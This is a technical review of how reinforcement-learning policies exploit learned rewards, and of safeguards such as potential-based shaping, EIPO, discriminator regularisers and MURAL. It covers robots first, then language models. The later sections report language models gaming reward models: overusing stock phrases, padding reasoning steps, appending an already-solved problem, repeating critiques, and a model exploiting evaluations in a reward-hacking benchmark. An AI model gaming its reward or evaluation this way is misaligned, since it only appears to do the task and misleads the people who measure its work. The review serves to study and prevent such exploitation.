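When the discriminator is trained alongside the policy, a falling reward can mean either that the policy got worse or that the discriminator got better at recognising the policy's behaviour. The designer can avoid this ambiguity by scoring old and new episodes with the same saved copy of the discriminator.

In the drawer experiment, learned reward and true success rose together, so it fits none of the three patterns. Counting each kind of failure separately would have revealed the problem. The measure of true performance also has to detect the failure. In the sideflip experiment, the position error barely reflected the missing flip.

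Designers often use a learned reward because they have no automatic measure of success. For such cases, *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, proposes a panel of other learned judges that the policy never trained on. At each checkpoint, the panel scores the episodes that the training reward approved, and the designer tracks how many it rejects. This should catch errors that are peculiar to one model, but not errors that the models share. For example, RoboReward gave wrong-drawer episodes an average of 0.95, the same as successes, so it would have approved most of the episodes in which Robometer's policies opened the wrong drawer.

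Wan and colleagues also explain why a published accuracy figure is a poor guide to this risk. Researchers measure accuracy on episodes not chosen for their high scores, whereas training pushes the policy towards exactly the episodes where the score is too high. Wan and colleagues call the study of how far a policy can be optimised against a learned reward "largely undeveloped" in robotics. The drawer experiment, published a month later, is an early attempt at such a study, on two simulated tasks and one real one.

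### Watching the highest-scoring episodes

A person who watches the ten or twenty episodes with the highest learned reward will usually recognise a dropped banana or an arm that blocks the camera. This takes little effort and needs no measure of success. The reviewer should watch from a different camera, because the view that produced the false reward may also mislead a person. The reviewer also has to know the instruction, because otherwise a robot that smoothly opens the wrong drawer will look successful.

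Reviewing the highest-scoring episodes reveals scores that are too high, but not good behaviour that scores too low. In the block-lifting task, GAIL's discriminator gave low scores to everything the agent did, so the agent's highest-scoring episodes would not have looked suspicious. Scoring a few demonstrations held out from the discriminator's training reveals this fault, as it did for Żołna and colleagues and for Xu and Denil. But a discriminator can pass that test and still give a high score to the throw at x = 3, which resembles neither the demonstrations nor the failures.

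### Retraining from scratch

Training new agents on the frozen reward is the most demanding test, because new agents explore in ways that the first one didn't. It requires at least one full training run, and preferably several, since McKinney and colleagues found that results differed widely between new agents trained on rewards of the same design. If a new agent fails, it may have exploited the reward, or the reward may have been too flat to learn from. The learned score can help distinguish the two, because an agent that exploits the reward ends up with a high score.

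Passing the test is good evidence only for training of about the same length. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that corrects a flawed reward function with feedback. New agents trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But when the glucose agent trained for far longer than the agents used in correcting the reward, its performance got worse. The extra training presumably let it find an error in the reward that the shorter runs hadn't reached.

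Retraining can't help if the designer judges the new policies by the wrong measure. All five drawer policies trained on Robometer succeeded more often than the original policy, but all five also opened the wrong drawer more often. A designer who checked only the success rate would have missed this fault in all five training runs.

### Checking a reward before training

The formula for the drawer results suggests a test that needs no training. The designer runs the original policy for a few hundred episodes, labels each one as a success, the failure of interest or another failure, and scores them all with the candidate reward. If the failure of interest scores higher on average than the episodes it could replace, training is likely to make it more common. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 episodes for this test, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

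Luo and colleagues applied the test to a second task, in which a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The original policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position, whichever cube it was. They therefore predicted that training would increase the mistake only when the decoy was in that position. With the decoy there, the share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the two other arrangements, it fell from 18% to zero.

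The prediction was right in all nine studies, and in seven the researchers made it before training. All nine involved a mistake that the original policy already made fairly often and that the researchers had thought to label. Longer training also produces behaviour that the original policy never showed. The test can't cover that behaviour because the designer has no examples to score, as when a robot arm has never thrown an object.

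## Which safeguards limit exploitation, and what do they cost?

The safeguards with the strongest guarantees use the outcome reward to correct the learned reward, so they need a measurable outcome. Safeguards that act only on the discriminator don't need one, but they mostly reduce what a policy gains from a wrong score rather than correct the score. Each safeguard also has a drawback, most often slower learning or another constant to tune.

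### Turning a learned score into a potential

In the last section's example, a frozen discriminator gave log-odds of −5 to a failure, 5 to a success and 25 to an arm that had thrown the object far past the bin. If the arm receives the log-odds as its reward at every step, a throw with 60 steps left earns 25 at each of those steps, or 1,500 in total.

The designer could instead use the log-odds as a potential Φ and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the outcome reward. With γ = 0.99, the throw earns 0.99 × 25 + 5 = 29.75 from this added term. Each later step earns −0.25, and the last step earns −25 because the potential must be zero there. After discounting, these rewards add up to 5. An arm that leaves the object on the table earns 0.05 per step and 5 at the end, which has the same discounted total, so only the outcome reward distinguishes the two policies.

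This works however wrong the learned score is, because the theorem doesn't require Φ to be accurate. It also removes the bias towards lucky successes. In the earlier example of grasping and scooping, the success visitation matching reward favoured grasping, the worse action, even with unlimited data. Using the same log-odds as a potential would leave scooping as the better action.

A bad potential can still slow learning. An agent that learns from a few steps at a time receives the reward of 29.75 long before it has learned about the −25. By Wiewiora's equivalence, Q-learning behaves as if it had started with an estimate of 25 for the thrown object, although no policy can earn more than 1. If each update moves that estimate a tenth of the way to zero, the estimate takes 31 updates to fall below 1. It usually takes longer because the updates also use the estimates for later states, which are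 too high as well. The designer can reduce the problem by using the probability D, which never exceeds 1, as the potential.

A potential can also make imperfect demonstrations safer. In the earlier POfD example, even a tiny imitation weight made the demonstrator's slow route better than the direct one. If the same score were used as a potential, no weight could make the slow route better, though the demonstrations might still delay discovery of the direct route.

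A learned potential works as a safeguard only when it is added to an outcome reward, because a potential-based reward on its own gives every policy the same return. It therefore can't replace the reward in pure imitation. AIRL includes a learned potential, but the reward it accompanies is also learned, so the potential can't correct errors in that reward.

### Potentials that change during training

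If the discriminator keeps training, the potential changes while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that earlier proofs assumed that a state's potential stays fixed. They extended the guarantee to potentials that change. For a step from s at time t to s′ at time t + 1, the shaping reward becomes

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Here Φₜ(s) is the potential of s at the time the agent visited it. Each potential then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum cancels as before.

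The cancellation fails if the potential for a visit changes between the step that adds it and the step that subtracts it. Suppose the arm grasps the object and receives credit for a potential of 0.8. Retraining the discriminator then lowers the potential to 0.6. If the next step subtracts 0.6, the arm keeps a reward of about 0.2 that is unrelated to the task. The program can avoid this by saving the 0.8 and subtracting it at the next step, or by updating the potential only between episodes.

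Even when shaping rewards are computed correctly, a changing potential makes the agent's value estimates out of date. If the potential of a state rises by 0.2, the correct shaped value of every action there falls by 0.2, which the agent has to learn from new updates. A discriminator that changes quickly can therefore slow learning, even if each version would be a good potential.

Qureshi and colleagues address this instability in a variant of AIRL. Their potential is *empowerment*, a measure of how much the agent can influence its next state. They use the current potential for s and an older copy for s′, which they update only every few rounds of training, and they report that this stabilises learning. But while the two versions differ, they don't cancel exactly, which weakens the guarantee.

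The agent's estimate of each state's value can also serve as a potential, with almost no extra computation because most methods compute it anyway. But if the estimates start at zero, the shaping reward is zero until the first success. The estimates can also reinforce their own errors, because an overestimate of, say, 0.2 for the next state enters the update twice, through the shaping reward and through the usual estimate of future return.

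### Caps and fading weights

A cap on the learned reward, such as the clipping in success visitation matching, limits the damage from any single wrong score but not the total damage, because the policy can collect the capped reward at every step.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, γ is 0.99, and the shaping reward at each step lies between −b and b. The total discounted shaping reward of two policies can differ by up to 127b. A success reward of 1 on the last step is discounted to 0.37, so b must be below about 0.003 for every success to score higher than every failure. A shaping reward that small may give the agent very little guidance. Designers usually allow a larger b and keep success ranked above failure in some other way, such as the ordering of stages in DrS.

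Orsini and colleagues tested clipping in imitation learning, where there is no outcome reward to protect. Clipping helped a lot with one less common reward, which can become extremely large because it contains an exponential of the log-odds. It helped slightly with −log(1 − D) and not at all with log D or the log-odds.

Another option is to reduce the weight of the shaping reward during training, so that it guides the agent early on but has little influence on the final policy. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the RND novelty bonus on 61 Atari games. A steadily falling weight did better than a constant one, but the best schedule differed between games, and in some, such as Carnival, the agent needed more exploration near the end. A fixed schedule can't adapt to this. A policy that has learned to exploit the shaping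 reward may also keep behaving the same way after the weight reaches zero, if it no longer tries anything that leads to success.

### Using the outcome reward to set the weight

Chen and colleagues' method, EIPO, adjusts the weight automatically. It trains a *mixed* policy on the outcome reward plus the bonus, and an *outcome-only* policy on the outcome reward alone. The mixed policy should maximise its combined return, but it must earn as much outcome reward as the best possible outcome-only policy.

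Nobody knows how much that best policy would earn, so EIPO uses the current outcome-only policy as a substitute. It gives the outcome reward a weight of 1 + α and updates α by the rule

α ← α − β × (outcome return of the mixed policy − outcome return of the outcome-only policy)

where β is a step size. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.5, and the two policies earn 0.4 and 0.6. The difference is −0.2, so α rises to 0.6 and the outcome reward counts for more. If the mixed policy earns more than the outcome-only one, α falls and the bonus gains influence.

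Running both policies separately would double the experience needed. EIPO instead alternates between them and uses episodes from one policy to update the other. These updates are accurate only while the policies behave similarly, so EIPO limits how far each update can move them apart.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the method in a small two-dimensional world with a goal at the top and randomly placed dots in a corridor at the bottom. The dots kept producing new observations, so the agent with an ordinary RND bonus stayed among them and did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO lowered α for the first half-million steps, while the agent was still looking for the goal, and raised it after about a million steps, once the agent was finding it.

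Across 61 Atari games, a run with ordinary RND had an estimated 0.49 probability of scoring higher than a run with no bonus, so adding the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of scoring higher than no bonus and a 0.59 probability of scoring higher than the falling weight. On a smaller set of games, EIPO also beat RND with a weight chosen separately for each game, which suggests that changing the weight during training matters.

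EIPO kept RND's advantage on the games where the bonus helps most. Its average score there was slightly higher than the best RND version's, but the uncertainty was far too large to rank them. Another method, which kept the two policies similar but didn't require equal outcome rewards, did very badly on these games. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that requiring equal outcome rewards is important.

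The evidence for EIPO comes from novelty bonuses, although Chen and colleagues suggest that it could balance other shaping rewards too. Its gains were less consistent in a preliminary test with a different bonus, perhaps because the starting value of α and the step size needed retuning. EIPO also helps little before the first success. If both policies earn nothing, their outcome returns are equal and α doesn't change, so an arm hovering over the wrong block can keep hovering.

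### Training the shaping reward on outcomes

A program can also learn the shaping reward from the outcome reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024) train two agents together. The first controls the robot and receives the outcome reward plus a weighted suggestion from the second. The second chooses that suggestion, a number within a fixed range, and receives only the outcome reward. A suggestion that leads the robot into useless behaviour therefore lowers the second agent's return.

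ReLara doesn't use a discriminator or demonstrations. Ma and colleagues tested it on ten simulated control tasks with sparse rewards and report better performance than six other methods, including RND and ExploRS. The second agent's suggested rewards are random at first, which Ma and colleagues argue helps exploration by pushing the policy in varied directions. But the second agent has nothing to learn from until the robot first succeeds, which still depends partly on luck.

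ReLara needs a second set of networks with their own record of experience. Ma and colleagues say it keeps the optimal policy consistent with the original task, but they have no formal proof that the two agents converge. The robot is always maximising a sum that includes the suggested reward, which may be wrong. Potential-based shaping has a stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on a second agent learning to suggest good rewards.

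Measuring the outcome can itself take many episodes. In the drawer experiment, policies trained on Robometer's score opened the correct drawer in about 27% of episodes, and those trained on the true measure did so in about 31%. A designer would need roughly 2,000 episodes of each policy to detect that gap reliably. Running that many is practical in a simulator, but it would take a long time on a real robot if a person had to judge each attempt.

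### Smoother discriminators

Without a measured outcome, the designer can only work on the discriminator. A *gradient penalty* lowers the discriminator's training score when its output changes steeply around the training examples. In the throwing example, the log-odds were 10x − 5, where x is how far the object had travelled. Suppose a penalty reduces the slope so that the log-odds become 2x − 1. The throw at x = 3 then scores 5 instead of 25, but a success scores 1 instead of 5. The throw still scores five times as much as a success, so a policy that maximises this reward will still throw the object.

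*Spectral normalisation* limits the slope everywhere, including far from the data, by rescaling each layer of the network so that it can't magnify differences in its input. If the slope can't exceed 1, the throw can score at most 2 more than a success, compared with 20 more without the limit. But shrinking this error also shrinks the useful part of the signal, since a success can then score at most 1 more than a failure at x = 0.

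Smoothing is more useful when the discriminator separates the two sets perfectly and its reward becomes flat. With a gradual slope between failure and success, the policy gets a higher reward for a small improvement. ADD depends on this smoothing because its discriminator's only positive example is perfect tracking. Zhang and colleagues compared five versions of the penalty.

| Where the penalty applies | Tracking |
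|---|---|
| Nowhere | Much worse, and training often failed |
| Points between the positive and the negatives, with a target slope of 1 | Much worse |
| The positive only | Better, but still behind the best versions |
| The negatives only | Among the best |
| The positive and the negatives | Among the best, with slightly faster learning |

AMP, the earlier method, applied the penalty only to positives. Doing the same in ADD would smooth the discriminator around perfect tracking, which the policy has not yet reached. The negatives are the errors the policy makes, so applying the penalty to them probably keeps the reward smooth where the policy needs guidance.

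The designer has to tune the penalty. The penalty may also keep the discriminator from putting enough weight on one important error, which Zhang and colleagues suspect happened with ADD's running character.

An *information bottleneck* limits how much the discriminator can learn about each example. The network compresses its input into a noisy internal summary, and training penalises summaries that carry too much information. A perfect classifier needs one bit per example to separate two equally large sets. If the limit is half a bit, the classifier misclassifies at least 11% of examples, even if the sets are easy to tell apart. The discriminator then can't be certain about everything the policy does, so it is less likely to give all of it the same reward.

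However, a bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator can use without selecting the features that matter. Detecting that the blocks are in one of the memorised arrangements takes no more information than detecting that the cube is in the air, so the discriminator in the block-lifting task could still rely on the arrangement. If the limit is too tight, the discriminator may also lose a distinction that the task requires.

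### Which regulariser works best

Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation are *regularisers*, changes to training that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely. Researchers often test a new regulariser while keeping every other setting fixed. Orsini and colleagues instead varied more than 50 design choices together and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with 11 demonstrations each. People provided the demonstrations for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and trained agents provided the rest.

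They first trained more than 120,000 agents with randomly chosen settings, removed the clearly bad options, and trained more than 250,000 agents with the remaining ones. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what a designer could expect from the best of 13 random combinations of the other settings. They averaged performance over all of training, so both fast learning and a good final policy raised the score.

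The comparison covered seven regularisers, including the gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, *dropout* (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), *weight decay* (which keeps the network's weights small), and Xu and Denil's correction for unlabelled successes. It didn't include an information bottleneck.

Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation was the best discriminator regulariser overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse and performed about equally. This surprised them because they hadn't seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation before. Agents did very well without any regulariser on the four easiest tasks. Regularisation helped more on harder tasks, such as making a humanoid walk or controlling a robotic hand.

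The discriminator's learning rate, which sets how much the network changes in each update, could partly replace a regulariser. Without one, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. A comparison that kept the discriminator's learning rate fixed could therefore exaggerate the benefit of a gradient penalty. Orsini and colleagues also found that drawing negatives from the longest possible record of the agent's behaviour worked best. This may also limit exploitation, because a discriminator trained only on recent behaviour could again give a high score to an old exploit.

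With human demonstrations, regularisation mattered more, and smaller discriminators and lower learning rates worked better. In the final comparison, Xu and Denil's correction was the best regulariser on the two tasks with human demonstrations. Agents on these tasks also learned better when the discriminator couldn't see the actions. These findings come from only two tasks, and the human recordings varied in length while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. Still, they are a reason to distrust settings chosen using only demonstrations from trained agents.

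The study measured how well agents performed on the true reward while their discriminators kept training, so it didn't test whether regularisation makes a frozen discriminator safe for a new agent. It also doesn't justify using the same setting for every method. A target slope of 1 was slightly better than 0 on most of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, but ADD tracked badly with that target.

### Less confidence away from the data

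A discriminator would be harder to exploit if its score became less confident in unfamiliar states. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) achieves this by testing how easily the classifier could label a state as either a success or a failure. Like VICE, it uses examples of the finished task as positives and the agent's own states as negatives.

To score a state, MURAL trains the classifier once with that state added to the positives and once with it added to the negatives. It takes the probability each version gives to the state's added label and divides the first by the sum of the two. If the state is unlike anything in the data, both versions fit the added label easily and the score is close to 0.5. If many similar states are negatives, the first version can't fit the added label well and the score is low.

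For a classifier that treats every state separately, this has an exact formula. Suppose a state occurs G times among the positives and N times among the negatives. With one more positive, the classifier gives the positive label a probability of (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). With one more negative, it gives the negative label a probability of (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The score is therefore

(G + 1)/(N + G + 2)

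A state that appears in neither set scores 0.5. Its score falls to 0.1 after the agent visits it 8 times, and to 0.01 after 98 visits. A state that appears 10 times among the positives and never among the negatives scores 0.92.

In the throwing example, this classifier would at first give the thrown object 0.5, which is less than a known success but more than familiar failures. The arm may therefore try a throw, but the score falls as throws are added to the negative examples. The uncertainty thus limits exploitation and encourages exploration. The formal version of success visitation matching does the opposite, because it gives the lowest possible reward to an action the agent has never tried.

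A real network also generalises across similar states, so an unfamiliar state that resembles a success can score higher than one that doesn't. Li and colleagues showed that this matters. When they removed the success examples from the uncertainty calculation and added the resulting novelty bonus to an ordinary classifier's reward, the agent did much worse. In one maze, an agent using the full method covered only about 70% of the possible positions by the end of training, mostly exploring those that brought it closer to the goal.

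Li and colleagues tested MURAL on two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, an ant in a maze and a robotic hand that had to move an object. It learned these tasks faster than VICE and often reached a better final result. It also did better than methods that rewarded only novelty, and at least as well as a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance. They acknowledge that a designer who knew the tasks well enough could probably write a better reward. All the tests were in simulation, so exploration could not damage real equipment.

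Training two classifiers for every state would be far too slow. Li and colleagues trained a network in advance so that one small update could approximate each classifier, which made the calculation several orders of magnitude faster. It still takes more computation than running an ordinary classifier. Without the advance training, a single update gave much worse results.

The protection also depends on continued retraining. Suppose the designer freezes the classifier, and an arm can stay for 60 steps in an unfamiliar state that scores 0.5, for a total of 30. An arm that spends 50 steps in familiar states at 0.01 and ten in a success state at 0.92 collects only 9.7. A classifier that kept training would soon lower the unfamiliar state's score. A frozen classifier therefore needs to score unfamiliar states more pessimistically, which would discourage exploration.

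### Failures that remain

None of these changes to the discriminator would reliably fix the problem in the drawer experiment. The original policy often opened the wrong drawer, so those states were already familiar, and a smoother score could still be almost as high for them as for successes. If the outcome were measured, the designer could use Robometer's score as a potential, and opening the wrong drawer would then bring no lasting reward. Otherwise, someone has to notice the mistake and label examples of it.

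A measured outcome can also be incomplete. If it checks only whether the middle drawer is open, a robot that opens both drawers receives the full reward. Potential-based shaping would then preserve the wrong optimum, and EIPO would compare the two policies by the wrong standard.

| Failure | Most useful safeguard | What it needs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The shaping reward outweighs the task | Learned potential, or EIPO | A measured outcome; a bad potential slows learning, and EIPO has only an approximate guarantee |
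| Successes that were partly luck mislead the discriminator | Learned potential | A measured outcome; the wrong action may still look better early on |
| Unfamiliar states score too high | Retraining on the policy's states, or MURAL | Continued training; a frozen reward keeps its errors |
| The discriminator separates the sets perfectly and the reward goes flat | Gradient penalty, spectral normalisation or a bottleneck | Tuning; may blur a distinction that matters |
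| The discriminator learns to reject the agent's successes | Xu and Denil's correction | An estimate of how often the agent succeeds |
| The discriminator uses irrelevant features | TRAIL, or a restricted input | Someone must know what is irrelevant |
| The agent gets stuck before its first success | MURAL or a novelty bonus | No guarantee of finding a success |
| A familiar mistake scores like a success, and nobody measures the outcome | None | Someone must identify and label the mistake |
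| The outcome reward itself misses the mistake | None | A better definition of the task |

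## Does the same pattern hold when training language models?

The pattern mostly holds. A language model also learns to raise its score under a frozen learned reward without giving better answers, and a discriminator that keeps training alongside the model can reduce the problem. But there is less evidence than in robotics that a learned dense reward speeds up learning. Language-model developers can also often use a program that checks the final answer instead, which takes little compute.

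### How the terms carry over

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Each token is an action, and a complete answer is an episode. The table matches the common rewards to those in the earlier sections.

| Reward | What it scores | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | The final answer, against an answer key or software tests | A hand-specified outcome reward |
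| Process reward model | Each step of the reasoning | A learned dense reward |
| Preference reward model | A whole answer | SORS, which learns from comparisons between episodes |
| Discriminator trained on demonstrations | A whole answer, or selected features of it | GAIL |

Training a language model on rewards from a checker is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The reward is sparse because a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a 1 or a 0.

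A process reward model fills this gap. In one version from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward for each step is log q, where q is the estimated probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. The estimate usually comes from a trained network, but *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) mentions versions that instead combine sampling with the outcome reward, for instance by completing the solution many times from a given step and counting how often the answer is right. It describes these versions as less prone to reward hacking than learned ones.

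### What a preference model doesn't measure

A preference reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the better answer. As in SORS, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that the first is better. If people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, the scores should differ by 1.39. In the robot arm example, holding the object at step 40 also had log-odds of 1.39, but there it meant that holding the object was four times as common in successes as in failures. The preference model's 1.39 describes only how strongly people prefer A to B. It isn't a ratio of visitation distributions, and it doesn't measure how often the policy produces either answer.

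A preference model scores one reply at a time, so it can't detect when a phrase is overused across replies. Suppose human counsellors start 1% of their replies with "Okay" and a language model starts 60% that way. A discriminator that retrains on the language model's replies would give this opening log-odds of being human of log(1/60), or about −4.1, so the language model would lose reward by overusing it. A preference model would give the opening the same score however common it became. If that score is even slightly too high, the language model gains reward by using "Okay" every time.

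### Preference scores that rise while quality falls

The 60% comes from a real training run. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reply as a counsellor and, separately, to write short stories. For each task, the reward came from a frozen preference model. They tracked quality with outside benchmarks not used in training.

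In both tasks, the preference score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell, which is the *divergence* pattern described earlier. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Repetition also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the preference model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the source of the writing prompts, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

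Their remedy, Dynalize, keeps the preference model frozen and adds penalties during training. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for bad habits that the preference model seems to reward, and can add one new penalty in plain words. A smaller language model then checks every answer against the current list. The reward is

preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

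The program removes a penalty once the policy stops triggering it. The table lists the benchmark scores at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, after 200 steps.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Stopping early would have avoided much of the damage, since the best counselling checkpoint without penalties scored 3.69. But the designer needs an outside benchmark to know when to stop, and the penalties also raised the best score. The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which is a weakness of the test. When another model, Kimi K3, did the grading, the gap at the end was slightly larger, 0.52 instead of 0.43.

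Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the preference model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the better answer triggered no penalty and the worse one triggered at least one, then retrained it on the enlarged set. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. The policy exploited the new model too, mostly through different habits. As in the throwing example, one round of retraining didn't solve the problem.

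Like a co-trained discriminator, Dynalize adapts its penalties to the policy's current behaviour. Its penalties are sentences that a person can read and delete, unlike a discriminator's weights. However, Dynalize can only penalise a habit after it has appeared in several answers, and checking every answer takes extra compute.

### Process rewards and the length of a solution

The number of reasoning steps can have the same effect as episode length did in the robot experiments. If a process reward model gives every step q = 0.9, the log reward adds up to −1.05 over ten steps and −2.11 over twenty, so a shorter solution gets a higher total. If the reward were q itself, the totals would be 9 and 18, so a longer solution would get the higher total. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies that observed both behaviours in mathematics. Some models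 added many correct but unnecessary steps and others used extremely few, without getting more answers right.

Averaging over the steps still leaves an incentive to pad solutions with extra steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward weighted 40% on the share of correct steps and 60% on a verdict on the whole solution. Between training steps 80 and 270, the solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 as the model split simple additions into several calculations. If both versions had two wrong steps, the share of correct steps would rise from 89% to 95%, adding about 0.02 to the reward even though the solution was no better.

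The same experiments produced a cruder exploit. The policy attempted the problem it had been given, then appended a different problem that was already solved. The reward model scored the whole text and assigned the full reward. With process reward models, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while a learned outcome model did not collapse until about step 400. Strict hand-written format rules, which allowed one answer with nothing after it, protected the learned reward from this exploit.

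### A process reward that rose as accuracy fell

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained language models to judge other models' answers. The judge reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the better one. Since a random guess is right half the time, rewarding the judge only for the correct choice often rewards luck. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong commercial model, wrote a flawed critique for 26% of its correct choices. On mathematics problems, by contrast, correct answers very rarely came from invalid reasoning.

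An added process reward favored critiques in which the judge made the same main points as a human critic. The first version measured recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made, and the judge learned to make too many points. The second version used F1, which also falls when the judge makes points that the human didn't. In longer runs with F1 and with a network trained to predict the process reward, the judge learned to repeat identical critiques. Its replies became far too long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

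A language model compared the critiques, and Wang and colleagues fixed the problem by instructing it to look for repeated arguments first. They give no figures for this failure, so we know that the exploit can happen but not how often.

Wang and colleagues' main design gives the judge a reward of 1 for a correct choice, plus a bonus of up to λ for the critique, and nothing for a wrong choice. This limits the exploit but doesn't rule it out. With λ = 1, a judge that is right 60% of the time and gets the full bonus on every correct choice averages 1.2, while one that is right 80% of the time but gets the full bonus on only 40% of its correct choices, and none on the rest, averages 1.12. Still, restricting the bonus to correct choices helped. When they also gave it for wrong choices, the judge's progress stalled or reversed late in training.

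The predictor network allows a clean comparison of frozen and co-trained rewards. The frozen predictor gradually lost accuracy as the judge's critiques changed, whereas the predictor updated on new critiques stayed accurate, and the judge performed better. This matches the VICE results for robots.

### Do process rewards speed up learning?

According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), these models make credit assignment more stable and policy learning faster. The survey cites gains in long coding tasks and in writing database queries. But the experiments described below mostly establish better final scores, which don't necessarily mean faster learning.

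*PRPO* (2026) combines the two signals by rescaling the process scores and aligning them with the outcome reward. On mathematics benchmarks, this consistently outperformed GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *PRPO* also hypothesizes that training on the process reward alone may make the policy collapse, but the proof it gives is incomplete.

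In the most direct comparison, Wang and colleagues removed only the process reward from their 7-billion-parameter judge. Accuracy fell on all seven benchmarks, and the average dropped from 63.4% to 61.6%. (Their table prints 64.8% for the full method, which doesn't match the seven scores beside it.) In a smaller test with human critiques for every example, the process reward's advantage appeared after about 70 training steps and lasted until the end.

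Computing the extra reward also makes each training step slower. Steps took 196 seconds instead of 156 with the smaller judge and 766 instead of 655 with a larger one, even though part of the scoring ran in parallel. A process reward that cut the number of steps by a tenth would therefore still have lengthened training. Success visitation matching sometimes halved the number of steps in robot tasks, but none of these language-model results establishes a saving that large.

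*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek left process reward models out of the training of DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model, partly because it found that the extra computation outweighed the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning. The survey adds that such models are still very good at picking the best of several finished answers or guiding a search. Both uses exploit the reward model's errors less, because the policy doesn't train on its scores.

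Rule-based checkers can also be exploited. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested language models on multi-step tasks with software tools, where a model could score well by exploiting the evaluation. It compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek trained for reasoning with rule-based rewards. On identical tasks, R1-Zero exploited the evaluation substantially more often. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the rule-based rewards caused the difference, but avoiding learned rewards evidently didn't prevent R1-Zero from exploiting the evaluation.

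### A discriminator against repetitive chords

The clearest case of a discriminator reducing exploitation comes from music. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody (*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*). The model isn't given the melody's notes in advance, so it has to anticipate them and recover from wrong guesses.

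The base reward combined frozen networks that scored how well the chords fit the melody with hand-written penalties for invalid output, silence, stopping early and repeating a chord more than four times in a row. The model exploited this reward by playing a few simple chords that fit almost any melody. The usual safeguard in language-model training, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, didn't prevent this.

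Wu and colleagues then added a discriminator, trained with chord sequences from human-written songs as positives and the policy's own sequences as negatives. The policy receives GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), once per sequence. If the policy keeps generating the same few chords, they become common among the negatives and the discriminator's score for them falls.

The discriminator trains on a two-phase schedule:

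1. For the first 200 policy updates, it updates once for every five updates of the policy.
2. For the remaining 800, it updates only when the policy's average discriminator reward over the last three updates is above 1. A reward of 1 corresponds to D of about 0.63.

The second rule gives the policy time to catch up with the discriminator, which keeps the reward from going flat. The discriminator updated 40 times in the first phase and 27 in the second.

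In the table, harmony is the share of moments when the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns across all sequences. The unfamiliar songs come from a collection that Wu and colleagues left out of training.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unfamiliar songs | Diversity, unfamiliar songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
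| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| With the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human-written chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator brought diversity close to that of the human-written songs without lowering harmony. Averaged over three training runs, diversity on the test songs was 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a gap several times larger than the variation between runs. The gain in harmony was small enough to be chance. The discriminator also restored diversity when a version of GRPO replaced PPO as the learning algorithm.

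Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems. They rated the one with the discriminator significantly higher than ReaLchords, an earlier system, for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". This comparison isolates the discriminator's effect less well than the one in the table, because ReaLchords also learned from only one of the three training collections and lacked a bonus for varied output.

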